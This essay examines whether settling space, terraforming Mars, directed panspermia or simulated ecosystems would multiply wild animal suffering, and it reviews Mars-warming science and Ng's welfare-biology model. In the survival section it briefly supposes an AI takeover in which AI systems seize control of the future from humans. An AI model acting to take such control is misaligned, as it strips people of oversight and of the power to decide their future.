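# Spreading wild animal suffering through space expansion and terraforming

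## What is the worry about taking wild animals into space?

Wild animal suffering is the suffering of animals that live outside human control, from any cause, including hunger, disease, parasites, cold, drought, injury and predators. A small literature in animal ethics, space ethics and effective altruism (a movement that uses evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good) deals with what would happen to this suffering if humans settled other worlds. For decades, scientists and spaceflight enthusiasts have proposed bringing life to lifeless planets, and the last stage of some of these plans is to introduce animals.

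On Earth, most animals die young, often from starvation, infection or injury, and those that reach adulthood still face the same dangers. Bringing ecosystems to Mars, or to planets around other stars, would create such lives in places that had no suffering before. These ecosystems could together be far larger than Earth's and last as long as their suns allow, and they might be impossible to undo. In *Will Space Colonization Multiply Wild-Animal Suffering?*, Brian Tomasik (2014) compared this choice to the old theological question of why a good God would create so much cruelty in nature. He thought people about to create ecosystems should first ask themselves the same question.

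### The premises

Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. Humanity survives long enough to leave Earth in earnest.
2. It expands into space.
3. It takes ecosystems along, or seeds them, and they come to contain sentient animals, meaning animals able to have experiences that feel good or bad.
4. Those animals suffer much as animals on Earth do.
5. Nothing outweighs that suffering, and nobody prevents it.

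If all five premises hold, expansion into space makes things worse, at least as far as wild animals are concerned. The premises about survival, expansion and the transport of ecosystems are predictions about people and technology. How the animals would fare is a question of biology that also involves a hard problem about consciousness. Only the last premise contains a moral judgement, since whether anything outweighs the suffering depends on what one values. That premise also includes a prediction about whether future people will prevent the suffering.

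Someone who gave each premise a 70 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones were true, would give the whole argument about a 17 per cent chance. These figures are made up, but they illustrate how modest doubts add up. The worry remains, because a one-in-six chance of filling several planets with suffering would still be serious.

People could settle space in artificial habitats with crops, microbes and no wild animals. One commenter on the forum post *Wild animal welfare in the far future* guessed that settlers would mostly do this, since building habitats looks easier than remaking planets. Two other proposals would bring whole ecosystems. Terraforming means changing a planet's air, temperature and surface so that Earth life can live there. Tomasik gives the usual order as hardy micro-organisms first, then perhaps plants, and animals last, if at all. Gary David O'Brien's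 *Directed Panspermia, Wild Animal Suffering, and the Ethics of World‐Creation* (2022) defines directed panspermia as deliberately seeding lifeless planets with microbes in the hope that they will evolve into a complex biosphere (all the living things on a world and the systems that sustain them). Terraformers would choose which animals to bring, whereas panspermists would send bacteria, from which animals might evolve in the very distant future or never. Because the senders would not live to see the outcome, O'Brien concludes that only values other than human wellbeing could justify such a mission.

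Tomasik's essay is largely a reply to defenders of those values. One of them, Michael Mautner, proposed a "biotic ethics" in 2009, which holds that life itself is valuable and that people should preserve and spread it. His "panbiotic" version aims to maximise living matter over the whole future, measured in kilogram-years, which multiply the mass of living things by how long it lasts. A tonne of bacteria that persisted for a million years would count for a billion kilogram-years, the same as a tonne of fish over that time. Mautner adds that the quality of future life matters too, and that people may want to favour conscious life. He supports the goal of maximising life by observing that organisms everywhere strive to survive and reproduce, as if that were life's purpose. Tomasik calls this an equivocation between what living things collectively tend towards and what a person should aim at.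 He seems right, but his objection doesn't apply to anyone who values life directly, without deriving that value from what organisms do.

Other supporters appeal more to admiration for life. Claudius Gros, who proposed seeding planets under the name Genesis Project, has said that life is beautiful and deserves a chance to flourish. Francis Crick and Leslie Orgel, who suggested in 1973 that an alien civilisation might have seeded Earth this way, had a moral concern about humans doing the same, but on Tomasik's reading it was mainly about planets that already had life. They seemed willing to go ahead if humanity were alone in the galaxy. Their concern did not take into account the animals that might one day evolve from the organisms sent.

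Tomasik also doubts that biological animals would make up most of the problem. He expects most agents that spread from Earth to be artificial, so he extends the worry to digital minds, which run on computers and might be sentient. Our descendants might, out of nostalgia, build a virtual forest with deer whose brains are detailed enough to feel a predator's teeth. Biologists might simulate evolution to study it. Designers might add a fly caught in a web just to make a simulated living room look real, and the fly might be sentient. These cases don't require a new planet, but they do assume that a computer program can suffer, which many people reject.

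### How bad, and by whose standard

The premise that animals in space would suffer as animals on Earth do rests partly on how most species reproduce. In *The Importance of Wild-Animal Suffering*, Tomasik (2015) quotes the science writer Fred Hapgood, who says that over a lifetime a lioness has about 20 cubs, a trout has 20,000 fry, and a cod has a million or more. If a population stays roughly level, an average of one offspring survives to replace each parent, and the others die before they can. Biologists call species that produce very many offspring r-selected. If the young can feel anything when they die, the typical life in nature is very short and ends badly.

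Much depends on that "if". Many of the young die as eggs or as larvae that may have no experiences, and Tomasik treats whether insects suffer as an open question. He still counts their possible suffering, by multiplying the chance that insects are sentient by their number, roughly a billion billion. He calls most such lives not worth living. A more neutral term is a net-negative life, meaning one that contains more bad than good for whoever lives it. His claim is about most animals, which are small and short-lived, and he allows that large, long-lived animals may do reasonably well.

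Even if biologists could measure all this, people would still disagree about whether to create a new biosphere, because they weigh good and bad differently. Classical utilitarianism holds that the best outcome has the largest total of happiness minus suffering. A classical utilitarian would score a world with 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering at plus 20 and consider it good. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. Someone who counted each unit of suffering twice would score the same world at minus 20. Some suffering-focused views hold that no amount of pleasure makes up for the most extreme agony, in which case this kind of sum couldn't settle the question. A follower of biotic ethics might approve of the world even if it had 40 units of happiness and 60 of suffering.

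The moral premise comes in stronger and weaker forms. The strong form holds that nature contains more suffering than happiness and that this decides whether we should take wild animals into space. The manuscript *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth* surveys the debate and reports that nearly everyone who had raised the concern at length built their main case on the strong form. The manuscript tries to make the case without it. It argues that creating someone exposes them to serious harms they cannot consent to, so merely expecting more pleasure than pain may not be enough to justify it, particularly when nobody can reverse the act.

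Mal Graham (2025), in *Transformative AI and wild animals*, reaches a similar conclusion without assuming that wild lives are bad on balance. Graham is strategy director of Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that promotes scientific research on wild animal welfare. Discussing the report with readers, Graham reported being "pretty clueless" about whether wild animals' lives are good or bad overall, but still opposed spreading animals because nobody knows how to make sure they would live well. Graham drew a comparison with pets, saying that one can believe the average dog has a great life and still hesitate to recommend a dog to someone with no idea how to look after it. This version of the worry seems the hardest to dismiss because it assumes so little, but it only gives a reason to wait, which would no longer apply if people learned how to care for a biosphere.

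### Where the idea came from

The economist Yew-Kwang Ng started the subject in 1995 with a paper called "Towards Welfare Biology", which proposed a science of how well or badly animals' lives go for them. Ng also offered an economic model in which, given certain assumptions, suffering in nature exceeds enjoyment. The paper was about the evolution of animal consciousness and suffering, and others extended the subject to space.

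Tomasik took that step early. His *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2011), which he revised until 2019, listed the spread of wild animals among several ways space settlement could increase suffering. The others included sentient simulations and computer processes that suffer as a by-product of useful work. The 2014 essay, which he salvaged from an unfinished conference paper, focused on wildlife, and the 2015 article made the point in an academic journal. In that article, he also suggested to campaigners that telling people not to spread wild animal suffering to space might meet less resistance than other messages about wild animals, because nobody would have to change their daily life.

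Philosophers began to treat the question at length around 2021. According to *The Animal Ethics of Spreading Life Off-Earth*, most earlier moral objections to terraforming concerned protecting planets for science or the value of untouched places. Émile Torres mentioned the animals briefly in 2018. O'Brien's paper, published online in 2021 and in print in 2022, made them its main subject, and papers followed from Oskari Sivula in 2022, Oscar Horta and Mat Rozas in 2024, and Asher Soryl and Anders Sandberg in 2025. Only a handful of authors have written on the question, and several of them comment on one another's drafts, so their agreement that the danger is real is weaker evidence than the same number of independent opinions would be.

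Around 2025 the question entered debates about artificial intelligence. If AI comes to do research better and faster than people, large-scale spaceflight could arrive in decades instead of millennia, and the values that people or machines hold at that time might determine what they do with the planets. Graham's report listed space exploration as one of the four challenges from advanced AI that matter most for wild animals. In March 2026 the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, held *AGI & Animals Debate Week*, a week of posts and voting on the statement "If AGI goes well for humans, it'll go well for animals". AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do the whole range of human intellectual work. The organiser's post, *Announcing: AGI & Animals Debate Week*, listed wild animals on new planets among the bad outcomes that could follow even from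 aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably pursues what its developers or users, or people in general, want. Such alignment would not protect animals if people wanted forests on Mars and did not consider what would live in them.

In *Mitigating Extinction Risk Isn't The Only Reason to Work on AI* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog gave a reason to think this blind spot could last. Almost everyone dislikes the suffering on factory farms and would end it if that were easy, but most people want wild nature to stay as it is.

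### The puzzle about survival

All of this challenges the belief, which people who work on existential risk usually take for granted, that reducing it is a rare project that seems good for everybody. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in *Extinction of the human species*, reports a definition of existential risks as those that threaten either the premature extinction of intelligent life from Earth or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential. Jan Brauner and Friederike Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, took the wider universe into account and still defended reducing these risks. They argued, among other things, that if humans died out, some other civilisation or an uncontrolled AI might settle space and do worse.

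Wild animals complicate the case because human survival could affect them in opposite directions. Survivors might carry ecosystems to planet after planet. They might also be the only beings who will ever have both the means and the wish to relieve suffering in nature, which would otherwise continue for as long as Earth stays habitable, perhaps hundreds of millions of years. The astronomer Milan Ćirković made a similar argument against Torres in 2019, saying that if humanity stays at home and dies out, animals will go on suffering on Earth and on any other planet that has them. Despite his alarm, Tomasik hoped that space probes might one day help animals elsewhere, an idea for which the philosopher David Pearce coined the phrase "cosmic rescue missions". In the 2011 essay, Tomasik estimated a roughly 70 per cent chance that space settlement would increase total suffering. That estimate leaves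 out happiness and covers suffering of every kind, including that of digital minds, so it does not measure the danger from wildlife alone.

The size of each possible outcome matters as well as its odds. If the suffering of Earth's wild animals over some long period counts as one unit, survivors who ended all of it would remove one unit, while survivors who created a hundred similar biospheres would add a hundred. Even a 2 per cent chance of the second outcome would add two units in expectation, which outweighs a certain cure at home. The balance can reverse if many planets already have suffering animals whom the survivors could reach and help, but nobody has found such a planet.

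The comparison also depends on how humanity is lost. A pandemic that killed every person would leave the rest of nature largely in place. In an AI takeover, humans lose control over the future to AI systems, whether or not they die out, and the effects on animals could vary widely. The forum post *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored* points out that an AI that took over Earth's resources and did not recreate sentient animals would end both animal suffering and animal happiness there. Another AI might take control from people but leave the forests standing. *Questioning the value of extinction risk reduction*, a reply to Brauner and Grosse-Holz, relies on the same distinction: someone who thinks the present world contains more bad than good, and expects it to stay that way, could regard the end of all life as an improvement but not the end of humanity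 alone.

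## How could life from Earth be spread to other worlds?

Whether survivors carry ecosystems from planet to planet depends on what they can build and how long they are willing to wait. The main routes are terraforming, directed panspermia and sealed habitats, but life could also escape by accident or exist only as software. Some of these routes could take only decades to produce an animal that can suffer, while others would take a billion years. The faster routes are mostly the ones people could control.

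### Spaceflight in late 2026

Almost every route for spreading life from Earth to other worlds starts with a rocket. Scripps News reported in *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time* (2026) that Starship, the largest rocket ever flown, first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and delivered satellites, although SpaceX cut the flight short for safety. Jones noted in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old* (2026) that the ship must still demonstrate major capabilities before it can fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars.

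NASA and SpaceX are both putting the Moon first for now. NASA expects to launch the first hardware for a Moon base by the end of 2026 and to land astronauts in 2028, according to ABC News' *NASA adopting Apollo’s urgency to build a moon base* (2026). It wants people living there permanently by 2032, according to an earlier ABC News article, *NASA says it's 'making a lot of progress' on moon base plans* (2026). SpaceX's head, Elon Musk, said in February that the company would build a city on the Moon before one on Mars, because the Moon might take less than ten years and Mars more than twenty. In December he hoped to land an uncrewed Starship on Mars in five or six years, according to Kommersant's *Илон Маск надеется на посадку Starship на Марсе через пять-шесть лет* (2026). His dates for Mars have slipped many times. Musk has also spoken of taking tens of thousands of people to a lunar base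 within a decade, a figure he admitted was rather outrageous when only a dozen or so people have ever been there, as Folk (2026) reported in *Elon Musk afirma que SpaceX enviará 'miles' de personas a la Luna*.

The shift toward the Moon matters for animals because anything that lives there will live indoors. The Moon has almost no air, and its gravity is too weak to hold an atmosphere for long. Mars is the nearest place where anyone seriously proposes establishing life outdoors.

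### Warming Mars

Mars has plenty of water, but nearly all of it is ice. The average temperature is about 210 kelvin, or minus 63 degrees Celsius. Researchers use two targets for warming it, which makes their results look further apart than they are. One is to raise the average to the melting point, which takes about 60 degrees of warming. The other is a rise of 30 to 35 degrees, which would be enough for a warm season in which ice melts over large areas. Most recent work uses the second target.

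Even the lower target, warming Mars from 210 to 245 kelvin, would take an enormous amount of heat. A planet radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature, so Mars would radiate about 85 per cent more. *A research roadmap for assessing the feasibility of warming Mars* (Kite, Essunfeld and colleagues, 2026) puts the extra heat at 1.3 × 10¹⁶ watts, several hundred times all the power humanity uses. No heater could supply that much, so the heat has to come from the Sun, either by reflecting more light onto the planet or by trapping more of what already arrives.

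The traditional plan for warming Mars was to release some of the carbon dioxide in its ice caps, soil and rocks, in the expectation that the warming would then release more. *Inventory of CO2 available for terraforming Mars* (Jakosky and Edwards, 2018) uses two decades of spacecraft data to estimate how much is available. The air on Mars now has a pressure of about 6 millibars, against roughly 1,000 on Earth. Vaporising all the carbon dioxide ice at the poles would raise it to less than 15 millibars. Strip-mining the best-known deposit of carbonate rock might plausibly add 12 more. Soil grains may hold another 40, but warmth from the surface would take about 10,000 years to reach the bottom of a 100-metre layer, and most of the gas would stay stuck to the grains anyway.

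Jakosky and Edwards estimated that people could realistically release enough carbon dioxide on Mars to produce about 20 millibars of pressure, which would warm the planet by less than 10 degrees. Bringing it close to the melting point of ice would take about 1,000 millibars. Most of the planet's early atmosphere has been permanently lost to space. They concluded that terraforming Mars was impossible with present-day technology.

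That finding has held up for carbon dioxide. Kite and colleagues accept it, and none of the methods they favour depends on releasing the gas. But Jakosky and Edwards set aside artificial greenhouse gases because they lacked a practical source, and did not consider solid particles. Artificial greenhouse gases still look impractical. Ansari and colleagues (2024), in *Feasibility of keeping Mars warm with nanoparticles*, noted that warming with fluorocarbons would take about 100,000 megatons of fluorine, which is scarce on the Martian surface.

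They proposed warming Mars with manufactured dust instead. Winds on Mars already carry fine dust to great heights, where it cools the surface by day because of the size, shape and composition of its grains. Factories could make metal rods or ribbons, a few thousandths of a millimetre long, that let most sunlight through and block the infrared wavelengths at which Mars loses heat. In climate models, two milligrams of these particles above each square metre of ground double the planet's weak greenhouse effect and warm it by about 4 degrees. To warm it by 35 degrees, factories on Mars would have to make about 60 litres of metal a second, if each particle stayed in the air for a year.

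Nobody knows whether the particles would stay aloft long enough, and Kite and colleagues call this the biggest uncertainty in the scheme. They think the particles must last at least four months, but there are no relevant measurements from Mars, where dust from a global storm settles in about three months. On Earth, particles last about a week in the lower atmosphere and a year in the stratosphere. The particles might also clump together and fall out. Computer models are somewhat encouraging. *Atmospheric dynamics of IR-active particles released from Mars' surface* (2025) tracked how the particles would move instead of assuming a fixed haze, and modelling of this kind suggests that the heat they trap would help to lift and spread them.

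*Terraforming Mars* (2026), a study of the industrial limits, describes warming the planet with particles as a process that needs constant upkeep. Factories must produce particles at a rate equal to the mass in the air divided by the time it stays there, so if particles last four months instead of twelve, the factories must make three times as many. Mars has no ocean and little air to store heat, so it would respond to a shutdown in less than a year. For a time, people could therefore end the warming by stopping production, though this would freeze whatever had come to live there. Gases made by living things might eventually take over the warming, after which stopping production would no longer cool the planet.

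Kite and colleagues estimate that the warming would cost 0.4 to 1.3 billion dollars per degree per year. For 35 degrees, that is 14 to 45 billion dollars a year, which is comparable to NASA's whole budget. They say the figures could be off by a factor of ten. The estimates also assume that clumping causes no problems and that sending a kilogram to the Martian surface will cost 2,000 dollars, a fiftieth of the price companies now advertise. Orbiting mirrors and heat-trapping sheets would be cheaper for small areas, but they do not scale up well to a whole planet.

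### From microbes to animals

*The case for Mars terraforming research* (DeBenedictis, Kite and colleagues, 2025) describes three phases for bringing life to Mars. First, engineers would warm the planet, perhaps by 30 degrees "well within the century", melting some ice so that living things could start to grow. Next, they would introduce microbes that can withstand the cold, salt, ultraviolet light and thin air, followed by algae and simple plants. Finally, as oxygen built up, complex plants and perhaps trees would grow.

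The microbes look like the easier part. Different known species can grow at minus 12 degrees, at 7 millibars of pressure, or in strong solutions of perchlorate, a toxic salt common in Martian soil. A pioneer species on Mars would need all three tolerances, so DeBenedictis and colleagues want to engineer one. They argue that a sensible debate requires better research, but do not claim that any of this will work or that people should do it. Kite and several others signed both this paper and the 2026 roadmap, so the two are far from independent opinions.

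The third phase of the plan aims at a biosphere with plants and "not necessarily animal life", so deliberately introducing animals to Mars would require a further decision. That restraint might not last for centuries. Evolution is far too slow to produce animals on the timescale of a terraforming project, so they would arrive only if people brought them, on purpose or as stowaways.

The other limit on the speed of terraforming is oxygen. DeBenedictis and colleagues set a target of 100 millibars, about half the oxygen pressure at sea level on Earth, and they expect photosynthesis alone to take millennia to produce it. A rough calculation shows why. Because gravity on Mars is weak, reaching that pressure takes about 2.7 tonnes of oxygen above every square metre. Life on Earth produces roughly half a kilogram per square metre a year, after subtracting what plants use themselves. If all of Mars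 were as productive as Earth, and nothing that grew there ever rotted or got eaten, reaching the target would take about 5,000 years.

On Earth, nearly all plant matter rots or gets eaten, which uses up the oxygen the plants released. Terraformers who wanted oxygen to build up quickly would have to bury dead plants before they decayed, and would have a practical reason to keep grazing animals out.

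The shortage of carbon dioxide also limits how much oxygen plants could produce. When a plant splits water to release oxygen, it must bind the leftover hydrogen to something, normally carbon dioxide. Each molecule of carbon dioxide allows at most one molecule of oxygen, so the 20 millibars that Jakosky and Edwards thought people could release would yield only about 15 millibars of oxygen. Some microbes can use sulphates or iron oxides instead, and Mars has both, but nobody knows whether there is enough within reach. If there isn't, people will never breathe unaided on the surface unless they import gas from elsewhere in the solar system.

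Advanced AI could shorten parts of this process by speeding up research and running factories without human crews. Machines could also split water to make oxygen instead of waiting for plants to produce it. Making 100 millibars of oxygen this way within a century would still take about a hundred times the power humanity now uses. The process could therefore take less than millennia, but only with an industry far larger than any on Earth, and a civilisation with that much power might prefer to use it for something other than growing a forest on Mars.

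Small animals wouldn't need the full 100 millibars, because some worms and insects get by on much less oxygen than mammals do. Gardeners might want them to work the soil or pollinate plants. A reasonable guess is that they could live outdoors on Mars some centuries after warming began, while birds and mammals could not for thousands of years. The earliest animals to arrive would also be the most numerous and have the most offspring, which matters if worms and insects can suffer.

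### Sending microbes to the stars

Directed panspermia requires none of this engineering. The sender launches a capsule of microbes at a chosen target and does nothing more. Crick and Orgel imagined aliens sending microbes to Earth, but people could send them to other worlds in the same way, and *Pulsar Positioning System* (2017) notes that humans can already think of many reasons to try.

The obstacles are distance, aim and survival. A probe as fast as Voyager 1 would take about 75,000 years to reach Alpha Centauri, the nearest star system, and one travelling at a hundredth of the speed of light would take a little over 400. *Pulsar Positioning System* argues that slow travel may not matter if there is no hurry. That is true for the sender, but even frozen and shielded microbes would have to survive radiation for the whole journey.

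Aiming these missions is difficult. Michael Mautner, whose biotic ethics supplies the usual motive for them, calculated in 1995 that senders would need to know the positions of stars to within about 0.1 milliarcseconds. That angle spans about 19,000 kilometres at Alpha Centauri, or one and a half times the width of the Earth, and more than the distance from the Earth to the Moon at a hundred light years. The capsule must also slow down when it arrives, or it will burn up.

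*SETI in vivo* (2017) suggests aiming microbes at the huge clouds of gas in which stars form, because a planet is hard to hit. Each cloud can produce a cluster of hundreds or thousands of stars, and as the stars and their planets formed, some of the microbes might end up somewhere habitable. The odds for each microbe would be tiny, but microbes are cheap enough to send in large numbers.

Christopher McKay, Paul Davies and Simon Worden suggested in 2022 that a comet could carry microbes out of the solar system. Comets from other stars sometimes pass through, and a spacecraft could meet one and plant microbes in its ice, which would give them some protection from radiation. The sender would not need to build a starship. Catching the comet would be difficult, because it comes through at tens of kilometres a second with little warning. The sender also could not choose where it goes next, and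 it might drift for billions of years without coming near a planet.

Claudius Gros proposed a more deliberate plan in *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets* (2016), which would send robotic probes to planets that have no life of their own. Each probe would carry a gene laboratory to build and grow many types of microbes on arrival. It would mainly carry instructions for making microbes, so nothing would have to stay alive on the journey. No one has built such a laboratory, and a version light enough to send to another star is well beyond present technology.

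Panspermia could begin before terraforming because it needs only a few kilograms of cargo and a single launch, with no settlers or upkeep. One rich enthusiast could pay for a crude version. Terraforming Mars, by contrast, requires millions of tonnes of particles in the Martian air, decades of steady funding and probably the agreement of several governments.

Life existed on Earth for about three billion years before the first animals evolved. It took part of that time for complex cells, the kind that animals, plants and fungi have, to evolve, and part for oxygen to build up in the air. Because this happened only once, we can't tell whether three billion years is typical, fast or extraordinarily lucky. Many seeded planets might have only microbes until their stars died.

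Gros wants to improve those odds. He focuses on planets that are habitable for too short a time for life to start from nothing and become complex, and part of his paper examines how much seeding could speed up evolution. Sending complex cells would skip one of the slowest steps, and sending living single-celled organisms closely related to animals might save more time. Oxygen would still have to build up, so even on optimistic assumptions the process would probably take hundreds of millions of years. For anyone worried about wild animals, the choice of cargo is then the most important decision in the mission. Sending complex cells makes it considerably more likely that creatures able to feel will evolve than sending simple bacteria, which might never lead to any.

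*SETI in vivo* suggests that intelligent species might evolve on some seeded planets and go on to seed others. A single launch could therefore start a chain of seeding with no natural end. The chance of this is surely very small, but nobody could intervene once it was under way.

### Living indoors

People could settle space without living on a planet's surface. In the 1970s the physicist Gerard O'Neill proposed spinning cylinders several kilometres across, in which people standing on the inner wall would feel something like weight. Paintings from the period show woods, lakes and meadows on the inner walls. On Mars or the Moon, domes and buried halls would serve the same purpose. Building such habitats would require a base, which does not yet exist, then a supply of local materials, and then factories that can work those materials into large structures.

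Such habitats could contain animals much sooner than an open Mars. DeBenedictis and colleagues estimate that plants or machines could fill a 100-metre-tall dome on Mars with breathable oxygen in a year or two. Kite and colleagues cite a 2025 report by the US National Academies that prioritizes research in "an integrated ecosystem of plants, microbes, and animals" during the first human missions to Mars. The first animals there may well be laboratory animals, a few decades from now. Farmed fish or insects would probably come next, then pets. All of these animals would depend on people, who could treat them well or badly, so any suffering they experienced would not be wild animal suffering.

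Enclosed habitats would probably contain little wildlife. Space inside them is very expensive. Even at the low delivery price that Kite and colleagues hope for, shipping enough insulating sheet to cover one square kilometre of Mars would cost about 6 billion dollars. Few settlers will spend that much on space for wild animals. A small habitat also has little air and water in reserve, so a population boom or a plant disease that Earth would absorb could put everyone at risk. Settlers would therefore choose which species to bring and monitor them closely, and they could reach an animal they found in distress.

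Experience suggests that people would have imperfect control over which species live in a space habitat. Biosphere 2 was a sealed glasshouse in Arizona, a little over a hectare in size, where eight people lived for two years from 1991 with miniature ecosystems. The pollinating insects and most of the vertebrate species died out, while unwanted ants and cockroaches swarmed. A space habitat with soil and plants would probably also have small animals that nobody had planned for, of the kind that breed fast and die young.

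The argument from cost might also stop holding over time. Kite and colleagues describe plastic habitats in which algae produce the plastic for the next habitat. Researchers have demonstrated several steps of this in the laboratory but never the complete cycle. If it worked, enclosed land could become cheap and spread quickly, and rich societies might fill some of it with nature reserves, as they do on Earth. So engineered habitats make uncontrolled nature unlikely for the first century or so, and after that it depends mostly on what people prefer. Even then the areas would be modest, since it would take about half a million of O'Neill's larger cylinders to provide as much land as Mars.

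### Stowaways and simulations

Spacecraft have already carried microbes to Mars by accident, and people will bring far more. Kite and colleagues expect some microbes to leak from habitats but not to grow on the surface without shelter. Animals are less likely to escape. An Israeli lander that crashed on the Moon in 2019 was carrying thousands of tardigrades, microscopic animals that can survive drying out, but they cannot revive without liquid water. Accidental releases become more serious once a planet is warm. A Mars that suited mosses would also suit mites, which travel in soil. The planners intend to stop at plants, but keeping animals out would then require quarantine to hold for centuries.

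Simulating wildlife would not require space travel. Making something like Tomasik's virtual deer would involve mapping an animal's brain, or evolving an artificial one, then running it in a detailed enough virtual world. In 2024, scientists published a complete wiring map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A wiring map alone does not reproduce everything the neurons do, and whether a perfect copy would feel anything is a philosophical question that better maps won't settle. If it would, simulation could be the quickest route, since software can be copied in seconds and there is no wait for oxygen to build up. It is also the easiest to control, because the designer of a virtual forest can leave out pain, hunger or predators, or switch the whole thing off, which no one can do with a planet around another star.

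The times in the table are rough guesses based on the obstacles above. They run from the start of a serious project and assume that it succeeds.

| Route | Technical readiness in late 2026 | Time until sentient animals exist | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warming and greening all of Mars | Climate models and laboratory samples of particles; no test on Mars | Some centuries for worms and insects outdoors, if they are sentient; millennia for birds and mammals | High at first, because people choose the species and run the heating; lower as life spreads |
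| Domes on the Moon or Mars | No base yet; crewed Moon landing planned for 2028 | Decades, for laboratory and farm animals | High, except over pests |
| Large rotating habitats | Designs on paper | Probably a century or more | High, except over pests |
| Directed panspermia | Slow probes exist; nobody can yet deliver living microbes to another star's planets | Hundreds of millions to billions of years, or never | None after launch, apart from the choice of cargo |
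| Accidental contamination | Already happening with microbes | Perhaps never on Mars as it is; centuries on a warmed Mars | Low once organisms can grow outdoors |
| Simulated wildlife | Wiring map of a fly's brain; no agreed test for sentience | Unknown; possibly decades if software can suffer | Complete in principle |

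## Do animals in the wild suffer more than they enjoy?

Nobody has measured whether the lives of wild animals contain more suffering than enjoyment. Most people who think they do rely on a calculation about offspring. Several of its few inputs are unknown, and modest changes to them reverse the answer.

### The offspring calculation

Suppose a pair of fish has 1,000 young in a lifetime and the population stays level. On average, two of the young survive to breed and 998 die early. Let *w* be how good a survivor's whole life is for it, counting its pleasures, its pains and its death. Let *d* be how bad, on balance, a life that ends early is, and let *p* be the share of the 998 that can feel anything before they die. The total welfare of the brood is then

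2*w* − 998*pd*

which is negative whenever *w*/*d* is less than 499*p*. If all the young can feel, a survivor's life must be 499 times as good as an early death is bad just for the brood to break even.

The numbers in this example are invented. If one day of mild contentment counts as one unit, a survivor that lives for two years at that level has a life worth 730 units. If each of the others dies after an hour of pain a hundred times as intense as the contentment, its life is worth about −4.2 units. The two survivors add 1,460 units and the 998 early deaths subtract about 4,160, so the total is roughly −2,700. Other assumptions give very different totals.

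| Assumption | Total welfare of the brood |
|---|---|
| Starting case | −2,700 |
| Only one in ten of the dying young can feel | +1,040 |
| Dying takes ten minutes instead of an hour | +770 |
| Dying takes ten minutes, with pain ten times as intense as in the starting case | −5,470 |
| Each of the dying young has five contented days before its hour of pain | +2,290 |
| Survivors live six months instead of two years | −3,790 |
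| Survivors live ten years instead of two | +3,140 |

The age at which sentience begins matters because most deaths come early. Suppose 70 per cent of the young that die do so in their first week. If they can feel from hatching, the total stays at −2,700. If feeling begins after that week, only 30 per cent of the deaths count and the total is slightly positive.

The number of young matters too. The list that Tomasik quotes gives a pigeon only 150 chicks in a lifetime, compared with the trout's 20,000 fry. Under the starting assumptions, the pigeons enjoy much more than they suffer, while the trout suffer 57 times as much as they enjoy. The argument therefore applies to species with many offspring and has little bearing on elephants or albatrosses.

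Most sentient animals could have net-negative lives even if nature contains more enjoyment than suffering. If one in ten of the dying young can feel, about 100 animals in the brood have bad lives and two have good ones, but the total is still positive because the two live so much longer.

### Ng's model and the mistake in it

Yew-Kwang Ng made a version of this calculation in the paper that founded welfare biology (Ng 1995). He imagined a species in which each adult has ten young and three survive. If a survivor's life is worth 2 and a life cut short is worth −1, the ten lives add up to −1. If each adult had five young and two survived, the total would be +1. Natural selection favours the larger brood because it leaves more descendants, even though it produces more misery. Ng had no data on how animals that die before mating feel, but he found it hard to imagine that their lives could be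 good.

He also tried to show from evolutionary theory that suffering must exceed enjoyment. The model goes as follows:

1. Feelings evolved to guide choices. Pleasure rewards an animal that succeeds in surviving and breeding, and suffering punishes one that fails. The strength of the incentive is the gap between the two, *E* + *S*, where *E* is the enjoyment of a success and *S* the suffering of a failure.
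2. Feelings are costly. The human brain makes up 2 to 3 per cent of the body's weight and uses about 20 per cent of its energy. Ng assumed that enjoyment and suffering cost about the same to produce, and that each further unit of either costs more than the last.
3. Natural selection produces the strongest incentive that a given amount of resources allows. If there are *n* failures for every success, the species bears the cost of enjoyment once and the cost of suffering *n* times. With *C*ₑ and *C*ₛ as the two costs, *C*ₑ + *nC*ₛ is fixed.
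4. The incentive is strongest when a little more spent on either feeling would add the same amount to it. In symbols, *nE*′(*C*ₑ) = *S*′(*C*ₛ), where the prime means the extra feeling gained from a little more spending. Since suffering is the more expensive item overall, each failure ends up suffering less than each success enjoys.
5. There are still *n* failures for each success. Ng concluded from a diagram that their suffering would add up to more than the one success enjoys, so that *nS* is greater than *E*.

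Ng called this result the "Buddhist Premise", and for more than two decades writers on wild animals cited it to support a bleak view of nature. Groff and Ng (2019), in *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?*, showed that the last step of the argument was mistaken and the conclusion does not follow from the assumptions. Whether suffering exceeds enjoyment depends on how quickly the resources an animal needs to produce a feeling increase with the feeling's intensity.

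They gave a counterexample in which feeling grows as the three-quarters power of its cost. Each further unit of feeling still costs more than the last, as Ng required, but now *E* equals *n*³ times *S*. For the pair with 1,000 young, *n* is 499, and total enjoyment is about 249,000 times total suffering. If feeling grows as the one-quarter power of its cost instead, total suffering is 63 times total enjoyment. If it grows as the square root, the two are equal. The result therefore depends heavily on the exponent, which nobody has measured in any animal.

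Under the corrected theorem, suffering exceeds enjoyment if the square of the function relating cost to feeling is concave, meaning that the squared quantity grows more and more slowly as cost rises. It is reasonable to guess that feeling itself has diminishing returns, since people and animals get used to repeated stimuli, but no evidence shows whether its square does too. Groff and Ng therefore concluded that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect either suffering or enjoyment to predominate.

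They also tried a logarithmic function, because perception seems to work that way: people notice the difference between lines of 100 and 110 centimetres about as easily as between lines of 10 and 11. When nearly all young fail, the average excess of suffering over enjoyment then approaches ln((α*M* + 1)/2), where *M* is the resources available for feelings per animal and α is how much feeling a given amount of resources produces. Suffering predominates if α*M* is above 1. Oddly, this implies that animals with more intense feelings would tend to have worse lives, whereas most concern about suffering in nature is for small animals whose feelings may be faint.

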